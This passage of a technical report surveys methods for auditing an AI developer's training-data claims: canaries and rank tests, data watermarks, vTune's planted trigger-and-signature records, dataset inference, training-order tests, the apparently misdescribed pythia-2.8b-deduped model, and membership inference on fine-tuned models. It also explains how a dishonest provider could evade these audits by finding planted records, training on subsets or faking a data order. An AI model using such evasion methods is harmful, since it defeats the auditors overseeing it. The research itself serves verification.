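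Single documents remained hard to identify. With one threshold for every source and a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents, even with a nearly perfect reference model that no auditor would have. But a model the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good a reference, with an AUC of 0.745 instead of 0.767. An auditor with the company's data and code and a large enough budget could train a similar one.

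The company must not choose the held-out files itself. It could declare repetitive, machine-written files and hold out unusual ones, and the declared files would then have lower losses even if it had trained on neither group. Deriving the choice from a hash of the dataset is one way to prevent this.

If the company later trains on the held-out files, it causes the opposite error. Both groups then show similar signs of memorization, so the difference disappears and the result looks the same as if the company had trained on neither. An honest company could do this by accident, for instance by downloading a public copy of a held-out file.

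The Harry Potter problem can still occur after a fair draw. If the company used another model to write exercises based on the declared files and trained its own model only on those exercises, that model might predict the files unusually well without having trained on them.

### Planted records and the rank test

An auditor can also create a record solely for testing, which privacy researchers call a canary. The auditor writes 1,000 random strings, such as meaningless build codes, picks one at random and puts it in a comment in the declared dataset before training. The other 999 stay secret. After the company releases the model, the auditor computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

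If the planted string ranks first, the p-value is 0.001. A model that never trained on the string would rank the 1,000 strings the same way whichever one the auditor had drawn, so the probability that the auditor drew the top-ranked string is 1 in 1,000. More generally, the probability that such a model ranks the planted string among the first k of n candidates is at most k/n, so tenth place out of 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.01. If the auditor plants three strings, each drawn from a separate list of 1,000, and all three rank first, the p-value is one in a billion.

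The calculation needs no assumptions about the model's architecture or its other training data, and the auditor doesn't need a comparison model trained without the string. The auditor is also unlikely to draw a record whose loss is low by chance in half of all models. But the draw must be truly random and must not have influenced the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend strings that carry no useful information, so that nobody has a reason to quote them.

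The rank test limits false positives but doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a test of image classifiers at a false positive rate of 5% detected 5% of ordinary training images, which is no better than guessing. It detected 22% of images with deliberately wrong labels and 31% of canaries designed to be easy to detect.

Repeated documents are also easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted academic papers into the training data different numbers of times. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 6% of the papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are imprecise because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. A developer that removes duplicates before training would remove most of the copies.

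Canaries can be easy to spot. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) considers a data holder who finds the planted DNA sequences and deletes them before training. The planted sequences in that study were 64 letters long and the ordinary ones were 256, so length alone would have been enough to identify them.

### Watermarked data and verbatim extraction

A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. One version in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) uses 28 characters that have lookalikes in Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers. A random draw decides for each character whether its lookalike replaces it throughout the documents, which gives about 268 million possible patterns. The tester can check whether the model predicts the text better with the true pattern than with other random patterns.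 In source code, the lookalikes would have to stay inside comments to avoid breaking the programs, and a cleaning step that standardizes characters would erase them.

Other watermarks change which words a text uses. Zhang and colleagues describe one that uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and favours the green ones. A model that trains on the text picks up some of this preference, and a tester who knows the key can detect it even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces hard-to-predict words with synonyms that are even harder to predict. It reports higher AUCs than earlier methods, but unlike the rank test, an AUC doesn't provide a false positive rate for a particular dataset.

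Verbatim extraction needs no preparation before training. If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage from a short prompt, it probably didn't do so by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a passage continues for 50 tokens and two tokens are equally plausible at each step, there are about 10¹⁵ plausible continuations, so a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has about a one in a trillion chance of a false match.

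The estimate is rough, because real continuations are not equally likely and nobody can count them exactly. It also fails for a standard software licence, which has only one plausible continuation. The test's low statistical power is a greater limitation. The LiRA experiments on web text showed that most training records can't be extracted.

### vTune

Fine-tuning services have a verification problem close to the auditor's. A customer sends a provider a dataset and pays it to fine-tune a model, but the provider could save money by returning the original model. Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *vTune*, let the customer plant records that make the model respond to a secret phrase. The method works as follows:

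1. A language model writes two unusual phrases that suit the dataset, a trigger and a signature.
2. The customer copies a small sample of the records, adds the trigger to the end of each prompt and puts the signature at the start of each answer.
3. The customer mixes these records into the dataset and sends it to the provider.
4. When the model comes back, the customer gives it prompts that contain the trigger and counts how many answers start with the signature.

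The researchers tried this on seven datasets of 7,200 to 87,400 records, covering recipes, mathematics, medicine, code and other subjects. They planted 36 to 470 records in each, about 0.5% of the data in all but one case. A model passed if it produced the signature for at least 10% of the planted prompts. On most datasets, the fine-tuned models produced it for over 90% of them. The lowest rate was 36%, for one model on Japanese news summaries. The original models had essentially no chance of producing the signatures.

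The p-values were all below 10⁻³³, but they are less exact than the p-value of a rank test because they rely on an estimate of how likely a provider would be to guess the signature. The researchers made this estimate from 1,600 sample phrases per dataset. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the signature every time. In a separate experiment with recipes, one or two planted records were too few but five were enough, whether the dataset had 1,000 records or 100,000.

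This sensitivity is also a weakness, because a provider could train on only part of the data and still pass. The researchers calculate that if 50 of 10,000 records are planted and the customer requires half the signatures, a provider choosing records at random would need to train on about 51% of them for an even chance of passing. This assumes that the model learns the signature separately for each planted record, but the planted records all share one trigger and one signature. A provider that used a random tenth of the data would have about five planted records among 1,000. That was enough for the trigger to work every time in the recipe experiment, so the provider might well pass.

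The provider could also look for the planted records. GPT-4o found them only in a dataset of 100 records, ten of which were planted. Searching for the most common ten-word phrases would have worked better on the recipes and one question-answering dataset, where it would have reached a planted record within the top 0.5% of the data. The researchers consider this attack unreliable because the provider doesn't know how long the phrases are, but the provider could try several lengths.

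### Denying use and asserting it

In a copyright dispute, a developer that denies having used the data has an incentive to remove canaries, filter the model's outputs and suppress other traces, but no incentive to create false ones. A negative result therefore means little, but a positive result is strong evidence that the developer used the data if the test has a low false positive rate.

An auditor checking inclusion faces a developer that says it did use the data and wants the test to come out positive. If the developer can find the canaries, the random strings planted in the dataset, it can train on them and skip the rest. A p-value of 0.001 is then evidence that it trained on the canaries, but not that it trained on the other records. The auditor can make cheating harder by planting a different canary in each part of the dataset and testing them all. This would at least show which parts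 the developer had taken text from, provided it couldn't pick out the canaries.

A test's power, the share of canaries in the training data that it detects, matters more here than in a copyright case because the auditor also has to interpret failures to detect canaries. Suppose a test usually detects 95% of the canaries a model was trained on. If it misses most of the canaries in the declared dataset, the company probably did not use the data as it claimed. If the test usually detects only 10%, it would miss most of them even if the company was honest. The auditor should therefore measure the test's power in advance by planting similar canaries in a comparable training run.

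The company is again denying use in the case of agent transcripts, but the auditor is in a weaker position than a copyright claimant. Choi and colleagues list detecting additional training data from a different source as one goal a verifier might have. A publisher knows which articles it wrote and can watermark the next one before releasing it, whereas the auditor doesn't know which transcripts the company might have used and can't plant a string in a private collection or hold out a random half of it. Extraction requires neither, but it would work only if the model had memorized the transcripts well enough to repeat them.

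## Dataset inference and training-order tests: pooling many weak signals

A membership test on one source file is barely better than guessing, but the coding assistant's declared dataset may hold millions of files. A coin that lands heads 53% of the time looks fair after ten tosses. After 10,000 tosses, it will have landed heads about 5,300 times, six standard deviations above the 5,000 expected from a fair coin. Dataset inference likewise combines weak scores from many records to test whether a developer trained on the set as a whole.

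### How dataset inference works

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, designed their method for an author who suspects that a company trained on their books. The tester needs a suspect set, which the company may have used, and a held-out set of similar records that it can't have used. The method has five steps:

1. The tester randomly splits each set into part A and part B.
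2. The tester runs 52 membership tests on every record in part A. They include plain loss, zlib, Min-K%, comparisons with reference models, and measurements of how much worse the model predicts the text after someone adds typos or swaps in synonyms.
3. The tester fits a linear regression that uses the 52 scores to predict which set each record came from. Tests that separate the two sets get more weight.
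4. The tester applies those weights to part B, so that each record there has a single combined score.
5. A t-test compares the average scores of the two sets in part B. It divides the gap between the averages by the size of gap that chance would typically produce.

The weights have to be learned because no single test works on every kind of text. The synonym-swapping test, for instance, worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than chance on medical abstracts. The split into parts A and B is needed because, with 52 tests, a few will separate any two sets by luck. The regression will give those tests too much weight, but chance differences in part A shouldn't carry over to part B.

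Maini and colleagues tried the method on Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile but left out the Pile's validation set, which was drawn at random from the same sources. On the 12-billion-parameter model, 1,000 records were enough for a p-value below 0.1 on all 20 subsets of the Pile, and many p-values were around 10⁻³⁰. About 100 records would have been enough for more than half of the subsets. The method worked better on larger models and on models that had trained on duplicated text.

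The researchers checked for false positives by comparing two halves of each validation set, which the model had not trained on. All 20 p-values were above 0.1. This is encouraging but not very precise, since a test with a 14% false positive rate would still produce no false positives in 20 such trials about 5% of the time.

The result also owes something to how the researchers combined p-values. They repeated the procedure with ten random splits and used this formula:

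combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

If all ten splits give a p-value of 0.01, the combined value is 0.096, so the threshold of 0.1 is much stricter than it looks. The formula makes false positives rare but somewhat reduces the test's power.

The auditor can compute every score using the coding assistant's released weights. The held-out set is harder to get, because it must be drawn at random before training and kept private afterwards.

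### How many records the auditor needs

The number of records depends on how well the test separates single members from single non-members. Suppose that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and that the members' average is d standard deviations higher. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which gives

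d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. An AUC of 0.53 corresponds to a d of about 0.11, and an AUC of 0.68 to about 0.66.

With n records in each set, the gap between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n). To keep the false positive rate at α, the auditor counts a gap as significant only if it is at least z_α times as large as that. To detect real use with the desired power, the expected gap has to exceed this threshold by a further z_β times the same amount. Solving for n gives the number of records in each set:

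n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d²

For a one-sided false positive rate of 0.001, z_α is 3.09, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84, so the formula reduces to n = 30.9 / d². An AUC of 0.53 requires 2,729 records in each set, and an AUC of 0.68 requires 71.

This calculation assumes that the company used every record in the suspect set. If it used only a fraction f, the unused records score like non-members and the expected gap shrinks to f × d. The required number of records therefore grows roughly as 1/f². This is approximate because mixing used and unused records also slightly widens the spread of scores.

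| AUC on single records | Records per set if the company used all of them | If it used half | If it used a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 24,600 | 98,400 | 2.5 million |
| 0.53 | 2,700 | 10,900 | 273,000 |
| 0.59 | 300 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| 0.68 | 71 | 280 | 7,100 |

The row for 0.59 matches the average OLMo-Detect found for Python code. A company with millions of files could easily supply 300 for testing and hold out another 300, so the size of the declared dataset is unlikely to be the obstacle.

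A looser threshold would reduce the number of records needed. At the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used, but without their formula for combining splits, the test would need only about 800 records per set for an AUC of 0.53. But one in ten companies that had used none of their declared data would then pass.

The bell-curve assumption mainly affects the conversion from AUC to d, because averages over hundreds of records closely follow a bell curve even when single scores don't. The formula also assumes that the records are independent, but files from the same software project usually aren't, because they share functions, names and style.

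### Sentences, documents and collections

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how much pooling helps in practice. They adapted the method of Maini and colleagues, with ten membership scores in place of 52, and applied it to pieces of the Pile of different lengths. Here a collection's AUC is the probability that a random collection of used documents outscores a random collection of unused ones. These are the results for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters:

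| Unit | Scientific papers (arXiv) | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, about 43 tokens | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Paragraph, up to 2,048 tokens | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Document, about 14,000 tokens on average | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

A signal that is barely detectable in paragraphs becomes strong in a collection of papers. Results for the other two sources, Wikipedia and Hacker News, are less reliable than their averages suggest. Across five runs with different random choices, the standard deviation of the collection AUC was 0.13 for Wikipedia and 0.34 for Hacker News.

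The papers also show that pooling helps less when records aren't independent. A paper of 14,000 tokens contains about seven paragraphs, so 500 papers contain about 3,500. If those paragraphs were independent, a paragraph AUC of 0.53 would produce an almost perfect AUC for the collection. The measured AUC was 0.94, about what 500 independent scores would produce, as if each paper counted only once. An auditor who tests 3,000 files from 100 projects should likewise plan as if the sample were much smaller than 3,000.

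Pooling did not help with code from the Pile's GitHub files, where the AUC was 0.49 for paragraphs and 0.50 for collections of 500 documents. Averaging can't strengthen a signal that doesn't exist, and Puerto and colleagues estimate that pooling is worthwhile only when the paragraph AUC is above 0.51. OLMo-Detect found a clearer signal in code, but with different models and tests. An auditor of the coding assistant would have to measure the signal on a comparable model before relying on either result.

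### Significance and the share of data used

The 1/f² rule means that partial use is hard to detect with a small sample. With a large sample, even slight use can produce a very small p-value, which could be mistaken for evidence that the company used all the declared data. Suppose the AUC on single files is 0.59 and the company trained on only 5% of its declared files. With about 120,000 files in each set, the auditor has an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.001. That is strong evidence that the company used some of the declared data, but its claim to have used all of it is still false for 95% of the files. A smaller p-value, such as 10⁻³⁰, would be even stronger evidence that the company used some of the data, but it wouldn't be an estimate of the share used.

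The auditor can estimate the share of declared files that the company used from the gap in average loss between the declared and held-out files. Suppose a comparable training run shows that using a file lowers its loss by 0.020 on average, and the declared files in the audit have an average loss 0.008 lower than the held-out ones. If the released model memorizes as strongly as the comparable one, the company used about 40% of the declared files. But the gap would also be 0.008 if the company had used every file and the model had memorized each of them less, for instance because of a lower learning rate. The test measures only the product of the share and the strength of memorization, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the comparison run matches the released model's strength of memorization.

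The auditor can learn more by dividing the declared dataset into blocks, such as one per programming language, and testing each block against its own held-out files. This would expose a company that left out whole blocks, but not one that trained on a random tenth of every block, because all the blocks would show the same weak signal.

A fixed test can quickly become unreliable as the share of non-members in a set grows. Puerto and colleagues built small collections of questions for a model whose fine-tuning data they knew. The method still classified a collection as used when 20% of its questions were non-members, but did so only about half the time when half were non-members.

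A method that needs only text replies has a similar limit. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, designed it for commercial models that do not reveal token probabilities. It needs no held-out set and works as follows:

1. The tester takes five open models that have not trained on the suspect dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on it.
2. The tester looks for telltale records. These are questions on which fine-tuning moved the answers of all five models much closer to the answer in the dataset.
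3. The tester puts those questions to the suspect model and checks whether each reply is closer to the replies of the fine-tuned copies or to those of the originals.
4. If the fine-tuned copies win on more than half of the telltale records, the tester concludes that the company used the dataset.

The researchers tested this on four public datasets of instructions and answers. For each dataset they used 20 models that had trained on it and 20 that had not, and the method classified all 160 correctly. In a harder trial, they split each dataset in two, tested for one half, and fine-tuned the models that had not trained on that half on the other. The method then wrongly flagged two of 20 public models for one dataset and three of 20 for another. Adding more reference models corrected three of these five errors, but often left the method with fewer than 50 telltale records to base its result on.

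Zhou and colleagues state that the method fails when a company trains on less than half of the dataset, but in their results it sometimes failed at half or more. When they trained ten models per dataset on a random 75% of the records, the method missed one model on each of two datasets. At 50%, it missed models on all four datasets, including three out of ten on two of them.

They argue that use of a small subset is no longer a problem for dataset inference. That may be reasonable in a copyright dispute, where the tester could check individual records instead, but it is less so in an audit, because a company that trained on only a third of its declared dataset has still made a false declaration. The method takes a majority vote, so if only a third of the telltale records indicate use, collecting more of them will not change the outcome. With a t-test, more records can make up for a smaller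 share.

### The training-order test

Most developers shuffle their data before training, and a test can use this random order in place of a held-out set. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, published in October 2025, Rohith Kuditipudi, Jing Huang and colleagues base such a test on the fact that a model retains recent training records better than earlier ones. If a developer trained a model on its data in the order it recorded, the model should predict the later records slightly better than the earlier ones.

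The researchers had a different dispute in mind, in which one developer suspects another of passing off a copy of its model as an independent one. An auditor can do the same calculation with the company's data, its recorded order and the released weights:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of the declared records and notes each record's position in training.
2. The auditor computes the log-likelihood of each record under the released model. This is the loss with its sign reversed, so higher values mean better predictions.
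3. The auditor subtracts the log-likelihood under a reference model that did not train on the data in this order.
4. The auditor ranks the records by the result and again by position, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.
5. The auditor works out how often a random order would produce a correlation at least as high. That proportion is the p-value.

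Suppose the sample has four records and the model predicts the last one best, the one before it next best, and so on. Four records can be in 24 orders, and only one of them matches the model's ranking. If the model had nothing to do with this training run, all 24 orders would be equally likely, so the p-value is 1 in 24, or about 0.04. With seven records in perfect agreement, it would be 1 in 5,040.

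Real rankings agree far less than this. Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many records. With a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 records give a p-value of about 0.0008, and a million give about 10⁻²³. The test takes little computation. Scoring a million 64-token sequences with a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 75 minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

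Using a reference model cut the text the test needed by about a factor of ten. In a test of one Pythia model with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model, 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a similar Pythia model as the reference, and 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3, which is less similar. The choice of reference model affects the test's power but not its false positive rate, as long as the reference model is independent of the training order.

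As with a random draw of held-out files, easy text can create a false signal only by chance. Public web copies of the files don't matter either, because a model that trained on those copies has no connection to this particular order. The researchers tested six models that trained on neither of the two Pythia data orders, including Llama 3 and several OLMo models, and all the p-values were above 0.1.

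Companies normally release a model only after post-training, which might erase the trace. The researchers therefore tested 41 models that others had derived from Pythia and OLMo, mostly by fine-tuning or preference tuning. In 34 cases the p-value was below 10⁻⁸. The paper's abstract reports six exceptions, but its tables contain seven. Three were OLMo models with p-values still below 0.0001. The other four were derived from Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, and in three of those, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text, raising its loss from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

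A second pass through the data in a new order weakens the trace of the first order but doesn't remove it. After one OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, the test for the order of its first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, although it then needed 64 million tokens of text.

The test assumes the company recorded the order honestly. A dishonest company could finish training, compute the loss on every declared record and then write down an order that puts the best-predicted records last. The correlation would be high even if the company had used none of the data. To prevent this, the auditor can require the company to commit to the order before training, or to generate it with a public shuffling program and a starting number, called a seed. A company that tried a trillion seeds after training could expect to find one with a p-value of about 10⁻¹², but it could not reach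 10⁻⁶⁰. The test also fails if the company sorts its data, for example from easy to hard. If the company shuffles each training stage separately, the auditor has to test one stage at a time.

As in dataset inference, a very low p-value here does not estimate what share of the declared records the company trained on. If the company trained on only half of them but kept them in the recorded order, the correlation would be about half as large and the auditor would need about four times as many records. The test can also miss undeclared data completely. If the company mixed agent transcripts in among the declared files, those files would keep their relative order, and the later ones would still have slightly lower losses.

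### A false declaration in practice

The order test appears to have already exposed a false description of a widely used model. *Pythia* (2023) describes models in eight sizes, with two versions of each, one trained on the Pile and the other on a copy with duplicate documents removed. The model page for EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) names the deduplicated copy as its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this model and others in the family against both training orders, using samples of 100,000 sequences.

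| Model | p-value for the order of the full Pile | p-value for the order without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.8b | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 (an earlier version) | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | 0.96 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

The other models trained on the deduplicated Pile match the training order that EleutherAI declared for them, but pythia-2.8b-deduped matches the order of the full Pile. Low power doesn't explain its p-value of 0.91 for the declared order, because the test easily detected that order in the earlier version of the same model. Even a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ with 100,000 sequences corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05.

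An independent check by a different method supports the same conclusion. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated page on a personal website, describes restarting training from the model's published starting weights, once with the full Pile and once with the deduplicated copy. The author then measured how close the results came to EleutherAI's published weights. Training on the full Pile came closer in every comparison, although the differences were small. In the best reproduction, the distance was 2.36 for the full Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated copy. A control run on a much smaller Pythia model gave the opposite result, as it should have if EleutherAI had described that model correctly. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive".

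The same page also reports that several of the published files for the ordinary pythia-2.8b are copies or near-copies of pythia-2.8b-deduped. If Kuditipudi and colleagues downloaded those files, the top two rows of the table describe almost the same weights, so they are not independent results. The finding about pythia-2.8b-deduped doesn't depend on the top row, but the duplicate files make it harder to tell whether EleutherAI trained on the wrong dataset or published the wrong weights under that name. Either way, the declaration doesn't match the weights that people download.

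Two people from EleutherAI helped with the check, and its author says EleutherAI is repairing the corrupt files. EleutherAI does not appear to have published a formal statement about which dataset it used, but nothing suggests that it meant to mislead anyone. The model page dates from 2023, so the description had apparently been wrong for more than two years. Researchers often use this model to study how training works.

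Dataset inference would probably have missed the error. The declared dataset is the full Pile with duplicates removed, so nearly all its text is also in the full Pile. EleutherAI's documentation says that its models made just under one pass through the full Pile, so this model would have seen most of the declared text, and a test on that text would have indicated inclusion. The order test could tell the two datasets apart because each had its own random order, and it could identify the one EleutherAI seems to have used because EleutherAI had published both orders.

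## How detectable fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data are

Most of the results so far concern pre-training and mid-training data. If the company behind the coding assistant left agent transcripts out of its declaration, it most likely used them in post-training, where developers usually teach a model to use tools. OLMo-Detect's AUCs for supervised fine-tuning and preference data, between 0.50 and 0.62, suggest that such data leave only a weak trace. But researchers who fine-tuned models and tested them immediately afterwards have reached AUCs above 0.95. They used different tests and training conditions, and an auditor often won't know which conditions a company used.

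### The base model as a reference

The base model, which is the model before fine-tuning, is close to an ideal reference for a membership test. It differs from the fine-tuned model only by the fine-tuning, so the tester can check how much fine-tuning lowered a record's loss.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 machine-written educational texts for three epochs (passes through the data). Fine-tuning lowered the loss per token by 0.393 on these texts and by 0.331 on similar texts left out of training. About five-sixths of the improvement on the training texts came from learning their subject and style, and the remaining 0.062 came from memorization. The largest improvements were on terms common throughout the dataset, and were about as large for texts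 left out of training as for the training texts. A few such tokens can dominate a text's average and hide the effect of memorization.

Chen and colleagues count the short windows of text in which the fine-tuned model has a lower loss, instead of averaging the change in loss over all tokens. This limits the effect of any one token. Suppose that fine-tuning improves the loss by 0.1 on five of six tokens but worsens it by 2.0 on the third. The average improvement is −0.25, which points to a non-member. But a window two tokens wide fits in five positions, and the fine-tuned model does better in three of them, which points weakly to a member. The real test combines windows of several sizes. Across eleven datasets, it had an average AUC of 0.839 and detected 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The strongest earlier test had an AUC of 0.754 and detected 5.2%.

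*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) detects fine-tuning data using only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. A training step pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The push is about ten times as large when p is 0.02 as when p is 0.9. Training therefore changes the model most at tokens it predicts poorly.

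Take the code comment "Never restart the billing server on a Tuesday" again, and suppose that the model's first guess is wrong for four of its words. These are invented probabilities for the correct word:

| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.04 | 0.05 | +0.22 |
| restart | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| billing | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.69 |
| Tuesday | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.69 |

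The increases add up to 1.61 and the decreases to 0.18. The score is the first sum divided by the second, or about 8.8, and a high score suggests membership. The exact formula matters less than the choice of tokens. In one comparison, the share of these tokens that became more probable gave an AUC of 0.904, against 0.895 for the ratio. The ratio's AUC was only 0.797 on tokens the model guessed correctly.

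A third approach needs no base model. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) reason that a model has little left to learn from a record it has already trained on. They briefly trained a fine-tuned model further on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 on the members and 0.368 on the non-members. Their test imitates this extra training by putting a related example in the prompt, because they assume the tester can only query the model. An auditor with the weights could instead run the extra training on a copy of the model.

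### Strong signals in small experiments

The strength of these tests depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W it adapts. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. One such W in Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers for that matrix, less than 1% as many.

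*Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used standard tests to compare several fine-tuning methods and reported only AUCs. The table gives its results for plain loss and those of the two newer tests. The last column is the share of members detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Experiment | Model | Data | Method | Epochs | AUC | Detected |
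|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Wikipedia | Full | Up to 3 | 0.98 | 66% |
| | GPT-2, 124 million | AG News | Full | Up to 3 | 0.95 | 39% |
| | GPT-2, 124 million | XSum (BBC news) | Full | Up to 3 | 0.99 | 83% |
| | GPT-2, 124 million | XSum | LoRA | Up to 3 | 0.55 | 1.5% |
| | Llama 2, 7 billion | XSum | Full | Up to 3 | 0.999 | 99% |
| | Llama 2, 7 billion | XSum | LoRA | Up to 3 | 0.84 | 18% |
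| | Stable Code, 3 billion | Python code | LoRA | Up to 3 | 0.89 | 39% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion | Medical questions (HealthCareMagic) | Full | 2 | 0.94 | 17% |
| | Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion | Medical instructions (MedInstruct) | Full | 2 | 0.96 | 33% |
| | Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion | News summaries (CNN-DM) | Full | 2 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Hou and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Wikipedia | Full | 5 | 0.9999 | Not reported |
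| | Llama 2, 7 billion | Wikipedia | LoRA | 5 | 0.79 | Not reported |

A mismatch between members and non-members probably doesn't explain these results. Lu and colleagues drew both groups from the same datasets, and a blind classifier they ran on them had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54. The result on Python code is the most encouraging for an audit of the coding assistant. OLMo-Detect's average for Python code in pre-training was only 0.59.

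A high AUC doesn't always allow an auditor to identify single records with confidence. On the medical questions, the AUC was 0.94, but the test detected only 17% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The gap was wider when Ilić and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on Enron emails, where the AUC was 0.89 and the test detected 3.3% of members. A high AUC can be enough for an auditor who pools many transcripts, but accusing the company that trained the model over one transcript requires a high detection rate with few false positives.

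### What strengthens or weakens the trace

Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA had the largest effect on detection in these experiments. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the share of members detected fell from 83% to 1.5%, barely above the 1% that guessing would produce. The gap was smaller for Llama 2, so LoRA may reduce detection less in larger models. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference because Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0001, for both methods. Developers usually choose a lower rate for full fine-tuning, which should reduce memorization.

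LoRA also leaves a stronger trace when the added matrices are larger. When Lu and colleagues raised the rank from 32 to 64, the AUC of plain loss rose from 0.62 to 0.66. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, found the same pattern in Llama 2 models fine-tuned on reports of drug side effects, with smaller gains at higher ranks. In prompt-based tuning, a developer leaves all the original weights unchanged and trains only a few vectors that steer the model. Hou and colleagues found AUCs of about 0.48 for Llama 2 models adapted to Wikipedia this way, which is no better than chance.

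Training for more epochs makes fine-tuning data easier to detect, but one epoch can be enough. Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on news articles and tested it after each epoch. After the first, the AUC was 0.895 and the test detected 54% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. After the third, the AUC was 0.957 and the test detected 90%. Repeating individual records should have a similar effect, as it did for the papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted into mid-training data. A higher learning rate probably makes detection easier too, as Hayes and colleagues concluded for pre-training.

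Fine-tuning data is harder to detect when the dataset is larger. Ilić and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on growing amounts of Wikipedia text. Their test's AUC was 0.870 with 10,000 records, 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. The AUC of a test using plain loss fell from 0.583 to 0.542. Pooling records could make up for much of this decline, since by the previous section's formula a test with an AUC of 0.724 would still need only about 44 records in each set.

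How detectable a record is also depends on its position in training. Lu and colleagues divided a fine-tuning dataset into ten blocks and trained on them in the same order in every epoch. With a constant learning rate, later blocks were easier to detect because less training came after them to overwrite their trace. Many developers instead lower the learning rate gradually towards zero. With that schedule, detection improved from block to block at first, then became sharply worse for the last blocks because the final training steps barely changed the weights. An order test would lose power on this kind of fine-tuning because it relies on the model predicting later records better.

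A company that wanted to hide its data could, for example, use differentially private training, which limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise. Lu and colleagues combined it with LoRA on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and none of the tests had an AUC above 0.54. Private training takes much more computation, and the noise usually makes the model worse, so an honest company would have little reason to use it on ordinary code.

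### Why production models give weaker results

Many released models may memorize their fine-tuning data only weakly, though not all models do. OLMo-Detect tested the finished OLMo 2 models under conditions that differed from those of the small experiments in several ways, all of which make the data harder to detect.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. OLMo-Detect used no separately trained reference models, and tests without them also did badly in small experiments. Ilić and colleagues ran plain loss on Llama 2 models fine-tuned with LoRA and got AUCs of 0.55 on Wikipedia, 0.58 on XSum and 0.69 on AG News, close to OLMo-Detect's range. Their own test reached 0.77, 0.84 and 0.96 on the same three models. An auditor with OLMo 2's base models might therefore find a stronger trace of its fine-tuning data than OLMo-Detect did.

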